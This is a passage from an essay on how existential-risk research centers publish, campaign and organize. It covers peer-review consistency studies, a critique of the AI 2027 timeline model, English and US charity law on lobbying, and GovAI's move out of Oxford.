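| Forum post | Nobody | Minutes | People already interested | Useful with employers who read the forum |

The conference figure comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2021, authors submitted papers by 28 May, saw the first reviews on 3 August and got a decision on 28 September. The journal figure is only an estimate, which the mathematician Clara Torres Latorre gave in a comment on Bouchard's (2026) post *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*. Editors usually give her 60 to 90 days to review an article. She estimates that the whole process takes six months or more, including the search for reviewers, missed deadlines and revisions, but warns that the time varies enormously between fields.

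A rejected paper has to start again somewhere else. If each submission takes $t$ months and always has the same chance $p$ of success, the average wait for acceptance is

$$\frac{t}{p}.$$

A paper submitted to one journal after another takes eight months on average to be accepted if each journal takes four months to decide and has a 50 percent chance of accepting it. If each journal takes six months and has a 20 percent chance of accepting it, the average is two and a half years, though quick desk rejections would shorten it.

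Authors can spare readers the wait for formal publication by releasing a preprint. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) released Greaves and MacAskill's main defense of longtermism as a working paper in 2019, six years before the final version appeared in a book. Still, AI is improving so quickly that a paper on the newest systems may be out of date by the time reviewers approve it.

Journals matter most to people who still need a job. Zeilberger (2025), in *Peer Review is as Good as the Peers*, calls submitting to a journal "worse than having a root canal". As a senior mathematician, he can leave his own papers on a preprint server, but the papers he writes with students still have to go to journals. A young existential-risk researcher who might want to leave the field is in the same position as those students. David Thorstad, the critic of longtermism who worked at GPI, is now an assistant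 professor at Vanderbilt University, according to Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*. His CV lists papers in *Mind* and *Philosophical Studies*. A philosopher with only forum posts would have found it very hard to get that job, although an independent institute might have hired one.

### Two committees, one paper

The organizers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a reviewer's approval means by giving the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, and 166 completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

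The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when its new chairs repeated the experiment without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35 percent. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed about 27 percent.

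The committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A faculty that gives credit only for papers in the most selective journals may therefore be partly rewarding luck, though journal editors have more time than conference committees and can ask for revisions.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated why reviewers disagree. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts:

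$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the paper's quality as its reviewers all see it, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once scores are corrected for generosity, shared judgments of quality account for $1.28/(1.28+1.27)$, or about half, of the variation, and individual opinion accounts for the rest.

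Seven years later, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and among these the higher-scoring ones were cited more. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers and bad at recognizing strong ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers may be partly statistical, because their scores were all fairly high and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper is right, since researchers also cite well-known papers that turned out to be wrong.

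In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary but denies that journals therefore do a bad job of selecting excellent papers. An editor with fifty good submissions and room for ten could choose almost at random and still publish a good issue.

NeurIPS is one conference in one field, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on existential-risk papers. Whether reviewers' mistakes are random matters a great deal for an unusual subject. Cortes and Lawrence point out that inconsistent reviewers at least won't always discriminate against the same type of paper. An author with a strange idea can resubmit and hope for more sympathetic reviewers, but that won't help if every editor thinks human extinction is outside the journal's scope.

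### What FHI published

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI published 40 journal papers with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, or nearly six papers per person per year. In the same period it also produced 43 other articles and book chapters and five books, and had another 32 papers in preparation, according to Sandberg. Because journals are slow, work on some of the journal papers probably began before FHI was founded, and unpaid associates may have written others.

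Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this research may have been done to satisfy grants. Much of FHI's early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. By about 2010 its researchers had concluded that this subject would probably matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes, though academics were still interested in it. FHI's papers had satisfied reviewers, who judge the quality of a paper and not whether its author should have worked on something else.

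Ough reports that FHI's staff felt less pressure over time to publish in the usual academic ways, and their ideas came out in many forms. Bostrom's article on "information hazards", true information that can do harm, appeared in a philosophy journal in 2011. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced "existential hope", the chance that the future turns out much better than expected, in a 2015 FHI report. A British prime minister quoted Ord's general-audience book *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations.

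One idea that began as a blog post led to peer-reviewed philosophy papers. Bostrom suggested on Overcoming Bias, a group blog with close ties to FHI, that people who are unsure which moral theory is correct could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. The more plausible someone finds a theory, the more delegates it gets. Sandberg says this model inspired further research on moral uncertainty, which appeared in *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy* and culminated in a 2020 book from Oxford University Press. A fuller account of the parliament itself appeared only in 2021, as an FHI technical report.

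FHI's estimate of the natural risk of extinction appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and CSER's 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Both made claims about the physical world that scientists in established fields could examine, so a journal was an obvious choice.

### A forecast with a million readers

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, with detailed appendices and computer code to support its forecasts. The group said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some had seen only parts of it. Within weeks almost a million people had visited the website.

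titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, then went through the code for one section. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI. The section predicted when AI would become a superhuman programmer, based on how quickly the length of task it can do is growing. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

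$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

months. However large $n$ becomes, the total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months and 0.1, so on this curve AI can do tasks of any length at all within 45 months, even tasks that would take a person a trillion years. This is true whatever length of task it starts from. One reader changed the starting length in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for superhuman programmers moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

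titotal also found that the forecasters had treated the 10 percent as certain and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He had just released a new version of the model that fixed some of the problems, and he agreed to make further changes. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but still thought that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility.

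The critique appeared on 19 June, eleven weeks after *AI 2027*. NeurIPS authors had waited nearly ten weeks for their first reviews, so the public correction was about as fast as formal review. But by then a huge audience had seen the forecast.

The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks people get good criticism by posting a wrong answer at length on the internet and then listening. This worked for *AI 2027* partly because the forecast was famous. The physicist titotal had planned to ignore it and critiqued it only because it kept spreading. Few physicists would spend their spare time checking an obscure report, so its mistakes could go unnoticed for years.

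Even interested readers can miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had run the *AI 2027* code and distrusted the curve enough to set its probability to almost zero, but had not noticed how strange the curve was or found many of the other problems. A journal's reviewers might have missed them too, since they often don't run an author's code. But the *AI 2027* write-up contained almost no equations, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked for the formula above. Anyone who wrote it down would have had a good chance of noticing the 45-month limit.

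### Does the field trust unreviewed work too much?

In *Epistemics*, a series on his blog, Thorstad examines how effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, publish their research. It often appears in blog posts, forums, podcasts and reports from philanthropic foundations. He argues that forum comments are no substitute for peer review, because readers comment after publication, may know little about the subject, and can't make the author change anything. Reviewers also have a reason to be polite when a foundation pays them and tells the author who they are.

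A foundation can also ignore its reviewers. Thorstad wrote in reply to Bouchard that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. Some of the reviews were unenthusiastic, and the foundation didn't always act on them.

Thorstad also objects that most academics don't read work that has avoided peer review, because they assume it couldn't have passed. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to convince outsiders, even when their work is sound. Thorstad admits that his own blog is largely unvetted, but he published his main objection to longtermism in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

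People who defend publishing outside journals reply that journals have few reviewers who understand the subject. One economist had a paper on AI and human extinction desk-rejected seven times. When an editor did send it for review, a referee complained that its probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and lacked empirical support. No one could have supplied any, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. We have only the disappointed author's account, and the paper may have had other faults. But seven desk rejections in a row seem more likely to reflect a shared view of the subject among editors than bad luck.

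Still, the shortage of reviewers is often smaller than it seems. Few people are experts on existential risk as a whole, but a report usually consists of claims about biology, economics, ethics or computer models, and there are experts on each of these. The physicist who found the problem with *AI 2027* only needed to know how to examine a model. Thorstad's publication in a philosophy journal also shows that editors will publish philosophical arguments about existential risk, although he was arguing against the field's usual conclusion.

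Slow publication is a good reason to release a preprint but not to skip journal review, because an author can do both. The main drawback of review is the time spent on revisions, which may be a poor use of a researcher's year if the paper is about an AI system that will soon be obsolete.

### Which claims need which check?

Open comments are good at catching simple factual errors. Bouchard's post in favor of expert review originally recommended a commercial service that seemed to belong to Wiley, the academic publisher. Within a day, Torres Latorre had checked the service's website and found no sign of Wiley, and Bouchard corrected the post, a correction that would have taken a journal months.

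A philosophical argument can go to a journal while a preprint circulates, because it usually stays relevant for years and other philosophers are most likely to find a flaw in it.

Checking a computer model requires someone to run the code with absurd inputs, as the reader with the 15 nanoseconds did. A center could pay for this before publication. Bouchard suggests that experts should see the research proposal as well as the draft, so they can prevent a mistake rather than report it after a year's work. Torres Latorre spent 10 to 15 hours on her last review and thought $300 to $500 was a reasonable fee, though another commenter thought that too low. Three reviewers at $500 each would cost less than a week's work by a researcher whose post costs £80,000 a year.

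Peer reviewers can check whether an estimate of extinction risk follows from its assumptions, but they can't confirm that the chance of extinction this century is, say, 10 percent. Readers also need to see how much the estimate changes when someone else chooses the assumptions, so several independent estimates would be more useful than one in a good journal.

Advice has to reach a government before it decides. In 2021 FHI staff helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and a minister mentioned it favorably in a speech. Two or three outside experts can review a report like this in a few weeks, and the researchers can submit any new findings to a journal later.

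Research that could help someone cause a disaster needs a confidential check before release in any form, because a later correction can't undo what readers have learned. Ordinary reviewers may not notice the danger. In 2021, NeurIPS asked its reviewers to flag papers that raised any ethical concern. Of the papers that went to two committees, one committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, with only three in common. A center that studies engineered pandemics would be safer if it chose a few biosecurity specialists in advance and required its researchers to show them every draft.

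## How far can university researchers campaign for policies?

Governments often ignore good research, so some researchers want to campaign for the policies they recommend. English and American law lets them do much of this from inside a university. The main restrictions apply to what an organization does in its own name, and they are nearly the same for an independent charity.

### English charity law

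Most English universities are charities. More than 100 higher education institutions are "exempt" charities, according to the Charity Commission's *Educational charities must behave charitably* (2019). Oxford is one of them, according to the university's *University as charity*. Exempt charities must obey charity law, but they don't register with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Exempt universities are instead overseen by the Office for Students, which regulates English higher education. Its *Regulatory advice 5* (2018) says that it can't investigate breaches of charity law itself, and that the Commission can open a formal inquiry into an exempt university only if the Office for Students asks for one.

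A charity may campaign for a new law to support its purposes, but getting the law passed can't itself be one of those purposes. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines "political activity" as trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body. The Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new runway, but it would accept an environmental group that campaigned about airports as one of several activities. By the same reasoning, it would probably refuse a group founded only to get AI research banned, but a charity founded to save lives could campaign for that ban as part of its work.

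The definition doesn't cover campaigns aimed at private companies. A charity is engaged in political activity if it asks Parliament to make an AI company delay a new system, but not if it asks the company directly.

A university's purposes are narrower than those of many campaigning charities. The principal objects in the University of Oxford's statutes are "the advancement of learning by teaching and research" and the dissemination of that learning. A campaign by one of its centers has to serve those objects, and it is easier to argue that a report does so than that a petition does.

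The Charity Commission's *The Advancement of Education for the Public Benefit* also distinguishes education from persuasion. An educational charity can start from values that most informed people share, but on controversial questions it has to let people make up their own minds. If its purpose is to persuade them of a specific conclusion, it isn't educating them. A center can therefore assume that human extinction would be bad, but if it argues that a moratorium on AI is the best way to prevent extinction, it has to give evidence and deal fairly with the alternatives.

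The Charity Commission has applied this rule to think tanks. Its report *The Global Warming Policy Foundation* found that the educational charity's website promoted one position on climate change. Its *Legatum Institute Foundation case report* concerns a paper on Brexit written from a free-trade perspective. The Commission accepted that perspective, but said such a paper should present free trade as only one of several possible goals and explain with balanced evidence why it chose that one.

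The rule still applies. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the Commission's refusal to register the IFTCC, an organization that had claimed to advance education. According to LexisNexis' *IFTCC v Charity Commission* (2025), organizations formed even partly to change the law won't get charitable status.

In practice, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, gives them a good deal of freedom to take positions on policy. Its *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024) says the regulator expects research to be open-minded but will rarely intervene over allegations of political bias. In April 2026 the Commission cleared City of Sanctuary UK, a refugee charity that works in schools, after a complaint about political activity. Its *Regulator finds no evidence that refugee charity engaged in inappropriate activity* explains that the charity could criticize government policy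 and use teaching materials that reflected its view that people seeking sanctuary should be welcome.

### Did FHI's policy papers belong in a university?

After Oxford closed FHI, one critic sympathized with the decision, saying that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism. The critic cited a paper proposing a new national institute for biological security in Britain, and thought the paper didn't belong in a university even though its conclusion was right. Someone else replied that social scientists routinely recommend policies, many of them far more controversial, and that Oxford was unlikely to object to a biosecurity proposal during a pandemic.

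The reply is more convincing. Neither charity law nor academic custom requires researchers to stop short of making a recommendation. The critic would have a stronger case if the researchers had settled on the new institute first and then looked for reasons, without considering whether an existing agency could do the job. It's hard to tell from a finished paper whether the conclusion came first, but a reader can check whether the paper takes the alternatives seriously.

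### American tax law

Private American universities and most independent research institutes are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. State universities are often part of state government and must also follow state rules.

The ban on supporting candidates is the simplest rule. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* calls it absolute, and an organization that breaks it can lose its tax exemption. Organizations can still hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters if they treat the candidates evenly. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, introduced the ban in 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*.

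Lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation, is legal in moderation. Since 1934 the rule has been that "no substantial part" of an organization's activities may be lobbying. Because nobody knows exactly what "substantial" means, Congress later gave most of these organizations the option of a spending limit instead. An organization that chooses it may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next and 5 percent of the rest. For an institute that spends $2 million a year, the limit in dollars is

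$$0.20(500{,}000) + 0.15(500{,}000) + 0.10(500{,}000) + 0.05(500{,}000) = 250{,}000.$$

Only a quarter of this limit, $62,500, can pay for urging the public to contact legislators. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which an organization reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A university that spends $5 billion a year would have to share the same $1 million among all its departments, including the office that lobbies for research funding. The optional limit is therefore much more useful to a small institute than to a large university.

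Under American tax rules, asking a federal agency to change a regulation isn't lobbying, because agencies don't pass legislation. The Charity Commission's definition of political activity in England, however, covers campaigning aimed at any public body.

Under Treasury regulations, an organization that argues for a position can still count as educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinions. Since 1986 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has applied this test by checking an organization's methods for claims without factual support, distorted facts, inflammatory language, and material that doesn't help its audience understand the subject. A center that argued for strict AI laws could pass easily if it showed its evidence, but the limits on lobbying would still apply to it.

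### Five things a researcher might want to do

A hosted center is legally part of its university, so if the center breaks one of these rules, the university has broken it. The table shows what the law generally allows, though a university may set stricter limits.

| Act | The researcher, personally | The center | The university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give evidence to a legislature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
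| Publish a policy proposal | Yes | Yes, if it argues from evidence | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sign an open letter | Yes | Yes, if it serves the university's purposes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Draft a bill | Yes | Yes, within the limits on lobbying | Yes, within the same limits |
| Endorse a candidate | Yes | No | No |

Giving evidence to legislators causes the least trouble. An English charity can brief members of Parliament on a bill while they are debating it. In the United States, testimony doesn't count as lobbying if a committee has asked for it in writing. If a university pays for a researcher to visit legislators uninvited and urge them to vote for a bill, that is lobbying.

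In the United States, a policy proposal usually isn't lobbying if it analyzes the arguments fairly and doesn't ask readers to contact their representatives. It can even reach a firm conclusion about a bill.

An open letter can commit the researcher alone or the whole center, depending on how the researcher signs it. "Professor of Biology, University of Cambridge" normally just identifies the signatory, and a note that affiliations are given only for identification makes this clearer. Signing as "Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" would commit the center, including colleagues who disagree. An election makes a letter riskier in Britain. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* says a charity may have to register with the Electoral Commission if the public could read its material as favoring the parties that share its policies.

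Charities can also help write laws. The Charity Commission credits lobbying by several charities for the Carers (Equal Opportunities) Act 2004. An American center that drafts a bill and urges a legislator to introduce it is already lobbying. Technical help with a draft generally doesn't count as lobbying if a committee asks for it in writing.

Researchers can endorse candidates as private citizens, in their own time and without using the center's website or email list. A director has to be especially careful. For example, the Commission says a charity can't allow its chief executive to sign a newspaper letter supporting a candidate "in that capacity". American organizations can consult an IRS ruling on 21 situations, which the IRS lists in *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations*.

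### Neutral universities, outspoken professors

Many universities avoid political statements that they could legally make. The best-known argument for this comes from a committee that the law professor Harry Kalven chaired at the University of Chicago in 1967. The Kalven report calls the university "the home and sponsor of critics" but not itself a critic. It argues that if the university took a side, members who disagreed would find it harder to say so. The committee made an exception for threats to the university's mission, such as a law restricting what its staff can teach.

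Harvard adopted a similar policy in May 2024, after months of argument over its statements on the war in Gaza. The university and its leaders no longer make official statements on public matters that don't directly affect its core function. Individual professors can still say what they like about AI or nuclear weapons.

The limits are less clear for a research center, because its director is an individual academic but also speaks for part of the university. If the director backs an AI bill in a newspaper, readers may assume the university backs it too. A university that stays neutral on policy would probably ask the director to sign as a professor rather than as director, which would do little harm to the campaign. It might well object if the center itself joined a coalition supporting the bill.

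Academic freedom protects professors who campaign for policies. In 1940, the American Association of University Professors and American colleges agreed on a statement that professors may speak as citizens without censorship from their employer, but should make clear that they don't speak for it. Many universities have adopted the statement. The protection is weaker for a researcher on a two-year contract, because the university can decline to renew the contract without giving a political reason.

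The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 strengthened the statutory duties of universities in England when its main provisions came into force on 1 August 2025. Universities must take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful free speech, including academics' freedom to question received wisdom and express unpopular opinions without risking their jobs or promotion. When these duties began, the government had not yet started the new complaints scheme and planned to repeal the right to sue a university under the Act. The Act protects both a researcher who argues that AI development should stop and a colleague who thinks existential risk is nonsense, but it doesn't require the university to campaign for either view.

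### Would leaving the university help?

A center that leaves its university to become an independent charity still can't endorse candidates, exist for a political purpose or lobby without limit. In England it may face closer supervision, because a registered charity answers directly to the Charity Commission, which doesn't need the Office for Students' permission to investigate it.

Independence does let the founders choose broader purposes. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, promoting a point of view may further another charitable aim, though it doesn't count as education. The Commission accepted, for example, an animal welfare charity's emotive campaign for a ban on hunting with dogs. An independent charity whose purpose was to save lives could campaign just as openly for tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, whereas a university center would have to connect the same campaign to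 learning.

An independent institute also has no vice-chancellor who might worry that its campaign will annoy a minister while the university is asking for money. But its employees could have less personal freedom. The Charity Commission's *Regulatory alert issued to charitable think tanks* (2018), since withdrawn, told charities that the views employees publish in reports count as the charity's own. This makes some sense for a think tank with ten staff, but not for a university, whose professors regularly contradict each other. England's free speech law would also make it difficult for a university to enforce a single position.

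The biggest practical advantage of leaving a university is that an institute can easily work alongside a separate lobbying organization. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, has a sister organization that lobbies, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. As a 501(c)(4) organization, the fund can spend without limit on lobbying, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible.

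The Charity Commission also accepts charities in England being paired with non-charitable campaigning organizations. After the Commission criticized its website, the Global Warming Policy Foundation set up a separate, non-charitable forum to campaign. The two organizations need separate accounts, because charitable money must not fund activities outside the charity's purposes. They may also need separate staff, or careful records of how shared staff spend their time.

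A hosted center would need its university's agreement to set up a sister organization, and few universities would want to be known for owning a lobbying group. However, a separate group can use the center's published research without involving the university. The Commission suggests that campaigning charities might commission work from academics so that people see the charities' figures as objective, but this works only if the academics are free to publish results the charities don't like.

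### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Obeying lobbying law doesn't protect a center from politicians. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied online abuse and false rumors about American elections and COVID-19. Republicans accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford was winding it down. Its founding director had left in November, its research director's contract had just expired without renewal, and managers had told others on the eight-person team to look for new jobs. Platformer said the observatory would do no more research on elections.

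By then conservative groups had sued the observatory or its researchers three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students. A congressional committee led by the Republican Jim Jordan had also demanded documents and, according to Platformer, published students' names. Jordan greeted the news with "Free speech wins again!" (Jackson, 2024, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*). In *A Rare Win for Free Speech* (2024), the journalist Taibbi called it an apparent victory for opponents of censorship but wondered whether it was illusory.

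Stanford disputes this account. In an update, the Stanford Internet Observatory denies that the university shut it down or dismantled it because of outside pressure. It says that work on child safety and some research on misinformation around the 2024 election would continue under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor. It also says that its founding grants would soon run out, and it condemns the lawsuits and congressional investigations for chilling research.

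Both accounts could be largely true. Like FHI, the observatory could lose much of its staff as contracts ended, without anyone formally closing it. Lawsuits can also worsen a funding shortage, because a donor may hesitate to support a center that might bring subpoenas. Even by Stanford's account, the remaining work would follow Hancock's research agenda. No public evidence shows what the university would have done if the observatory had found a new donor.

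An existential-risk center that advises on AI laws could make similar enemies, even if it never endorses a bill. A wealthy university can pay for the center's legal defense, but an independent institute with a budget of $1 million a year could go bankrupt before it won the same lawsuits, unless very good insurance or a donor covered its legal fees.

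## How have independent institutes fared?

One argument for leaving a university is that researchers need years without interference to discover anything important. The best evidence for this comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American nonprofit that was committing almost $700 million a year to biomedical research and science education when economists studied it. It funds scientists for long periods and lets them change what they work on. But the scientists stay at their universities, so this is better evidence for long-term, flexible funding than for independence.

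### What patient money does

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed.

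Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take more risks like this when failure harms them less. The Hughes institute usually appointed people for five years and renewed them at least once. Anyone it dropped got two more years of funding to wind down or find another source. At each review, scientists submitted only their five best papers, and they could abandon a project without asking permission. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, paid for a project that the scientist had planned in detail, and was hard to renew if the project failed.

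The economists followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but relied mainly on the NIH. The Hughes scientists were already somewhat ahead when they were appointed, so a simple comparison would have flattered the program. To correct for this, the economists estimated each scientist's chance $p$ of a Hughes appointment from their earlier papers, grants and career. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

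$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance has a weight of one ninth. The comparison therefore depends mostly on prize winners who could easily have been Hughes scientists. The economists left out four Hughes scientists whose records were too good to match with any prize winner's, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed advantage, such as one group being cleverer.

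On this measure, Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than comparable prize winners, 55 percent more papers in the most-cited 5 percent, and almost twice as many in the top 1 percent. In a simpler comparison, they also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Someone who was only getting better at science would have published fewer such papers, so the Hughes scientists were probably taking more risks. They also moved further from their old subjects, judging by the keywords on their papers.

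The gap between the two groups did not appear until four or five years after the appointments. The Hughes institute kept about 84 percent of its scientists at the first review and 72 percent of those who remained at the second, so roughly 60 percent passed both. FHI let its researchers choose strange questions, but its contracts were so short that most of them would have left before a slow, risky project could produce results.

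However, the Hughes institute could be patient because universities had already done much of the selection. It took nominations from them, and its scientists had tenure or were on the tenure track. FHI was hiring people with much shorter records, so giving each of them a five-year contract would have committed it to more bad hires.

The study has other limits. The appointments were not random, and the selection committee may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. Some of the effect could also come from bigger budgets, since Azoulay and colleagues found that the Hughes scientists had more money and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Citations, though a fair measure of success in cell biology, are a poor one for an institute whose main product is advice to governments.

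A donor who wants researchers to take more risks can fund riskier work at a university if the university lets the researchers spend the money. FHI, for example, had to leave much of its largest grant unspent.

### Why the AI governance team left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) comes closest to a before-and-after test of leaving a university. It grew out of two university groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe founded the center in 2018 as part of FHI, according to GovAI.

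Sandberg blames the faculty's restrictions for the team's departure in 2021, but the team gave another reason at the time. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explained that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told the center that he couldn't hold both posts, and that it could remain an Oxford research center only if he did. The announcement mentioned "much lower administrative overhead" only as background. It also said that most of the center's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

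Both accounts may be true, since a team that was happy with its faculty might have looked for another director instead of leaving. The team also had a reason to be tactful, because several people at FHI wanted to work with the new nonprofit and still needed the university's approval. By the time Sandberg wrote his report, FHI had closed and he had less to lose by criticizing the faculty. But if Dafoe's job offer decided the matter, the team might have stayed at Oxford longer without it, despite the restrictions.

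Dafoe's new job also worried a reader of the announcement, who asked how a center partly led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that it wanted a board on which neither industry, government nor academia had a majority, and that people would stay out of decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest. When GovAI relaunched that October, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list Dafoe among its senior leaders or board members.

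It's unclear why Oxford refused the dual appointment. If the university was worried about the same conflict of interest, its refusal was a useful check as well as an inconvenience. The new nonprofit could set its own rules about such conflicts, but it had to persuade outsiders that the rules were strict enough.

### What happened next

GovAI initially stayed nearby, saying at its relaunch that it was in the same Oxford building as FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity and another neighbor, was its temporary fiscal sponsor, handling its money while GovAI set itself up.

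GovAI describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization", and its first audit covered its 2024 accounts. So the team probably spent about three years outside the university but still partly dependent on another organization's administration. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and is now opening a second office in Washington, DC.

Its recent growth has been very fast:

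| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 30 | 40 |
| Researchers at the end of the year | 11 | 17 |
| Spending | about $6 million | $11.9 million |
| Three-month fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Applications | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The 2024 figures for spending and fellows are calculated from growth rates reported by GovAI. The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain because the GovAI director's letter lists 74 instead of 81. GovAI now has as many staff as FHI had at its peak, all working on a subject that a single FHI team once covered.

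GovAI also offers one-year visiting posts, which supported 15 researchers in 2025. These posts are even shorter than FHI's contracts, but they likewise let GovAI try people out, and it gave three former visitors longer-term jobs. Although GovAI is independent of any university, it hasn't copied the Hughes institute's patience, perhaps because AI policy changes so quickly that a five-year project could easily end after the decision it was meant to inform.

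GovAI's researchers and their co-authors produced 28 papers and reports in 2025. One of its directors, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. A British minister spoke at a GovAI event in London that November. GovAI also seconded staff to the British government and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. FHI's members did similar things with the benefit of Oxford's name, so GovAI doesn't seem to have lost its access to officials when it left the university.

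### Administration without a university

GovAI still had administrative work to do after it left the faculty. Its annual report lists eleven people who recently joined its operations staff, including two hiring specialists and a lawyer, while the research team grew by six. Some of the eleven look after the fellows and the London office, so they aren't all there to support researchers. But GovAI evidently has to do a lot of work that a university would otherwise do for it.

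About 60 percent of GovAI's spending in 2025 went on staff, including administrators. Another 20 percent, about $2.4 million, went on buildings and equipment, and the rest went on lawyers, accountants, other contractors, events and travel. A university that took 20 percent of every grant as overhead might well have been cheaper, since GovAI spent that share on buildings and equipment alone, before paying any administrators. However, that spending included the one-time expense of fitting out the new office.

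To get a rough idea of the total cost per person, count 35 full-time staff on average and treat 81 fellows for three months each as another 20 people for a year. The institute then spent

$$\frac{\$11.9\text{ million}}{35+20} \approx \$216{,}000$$

for each person-year. This is a lot for a research center, even in London and Washington. What GovAI gets for the money is control. Its hiring specialists work for its own director, so nobody in a philosophy faculty can decide that they are too busy to process a new researcher's contract.

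### Did leaving cause the growth?

Azoulay and colleagues compared the Hughes group with 348 scientists, but GovAI has only one obvious comparison, the part of FHI that stayed at Oxford. The two shared a building and their main funder. FHI shrank and then closed, while GovAI was still growing in 2025.

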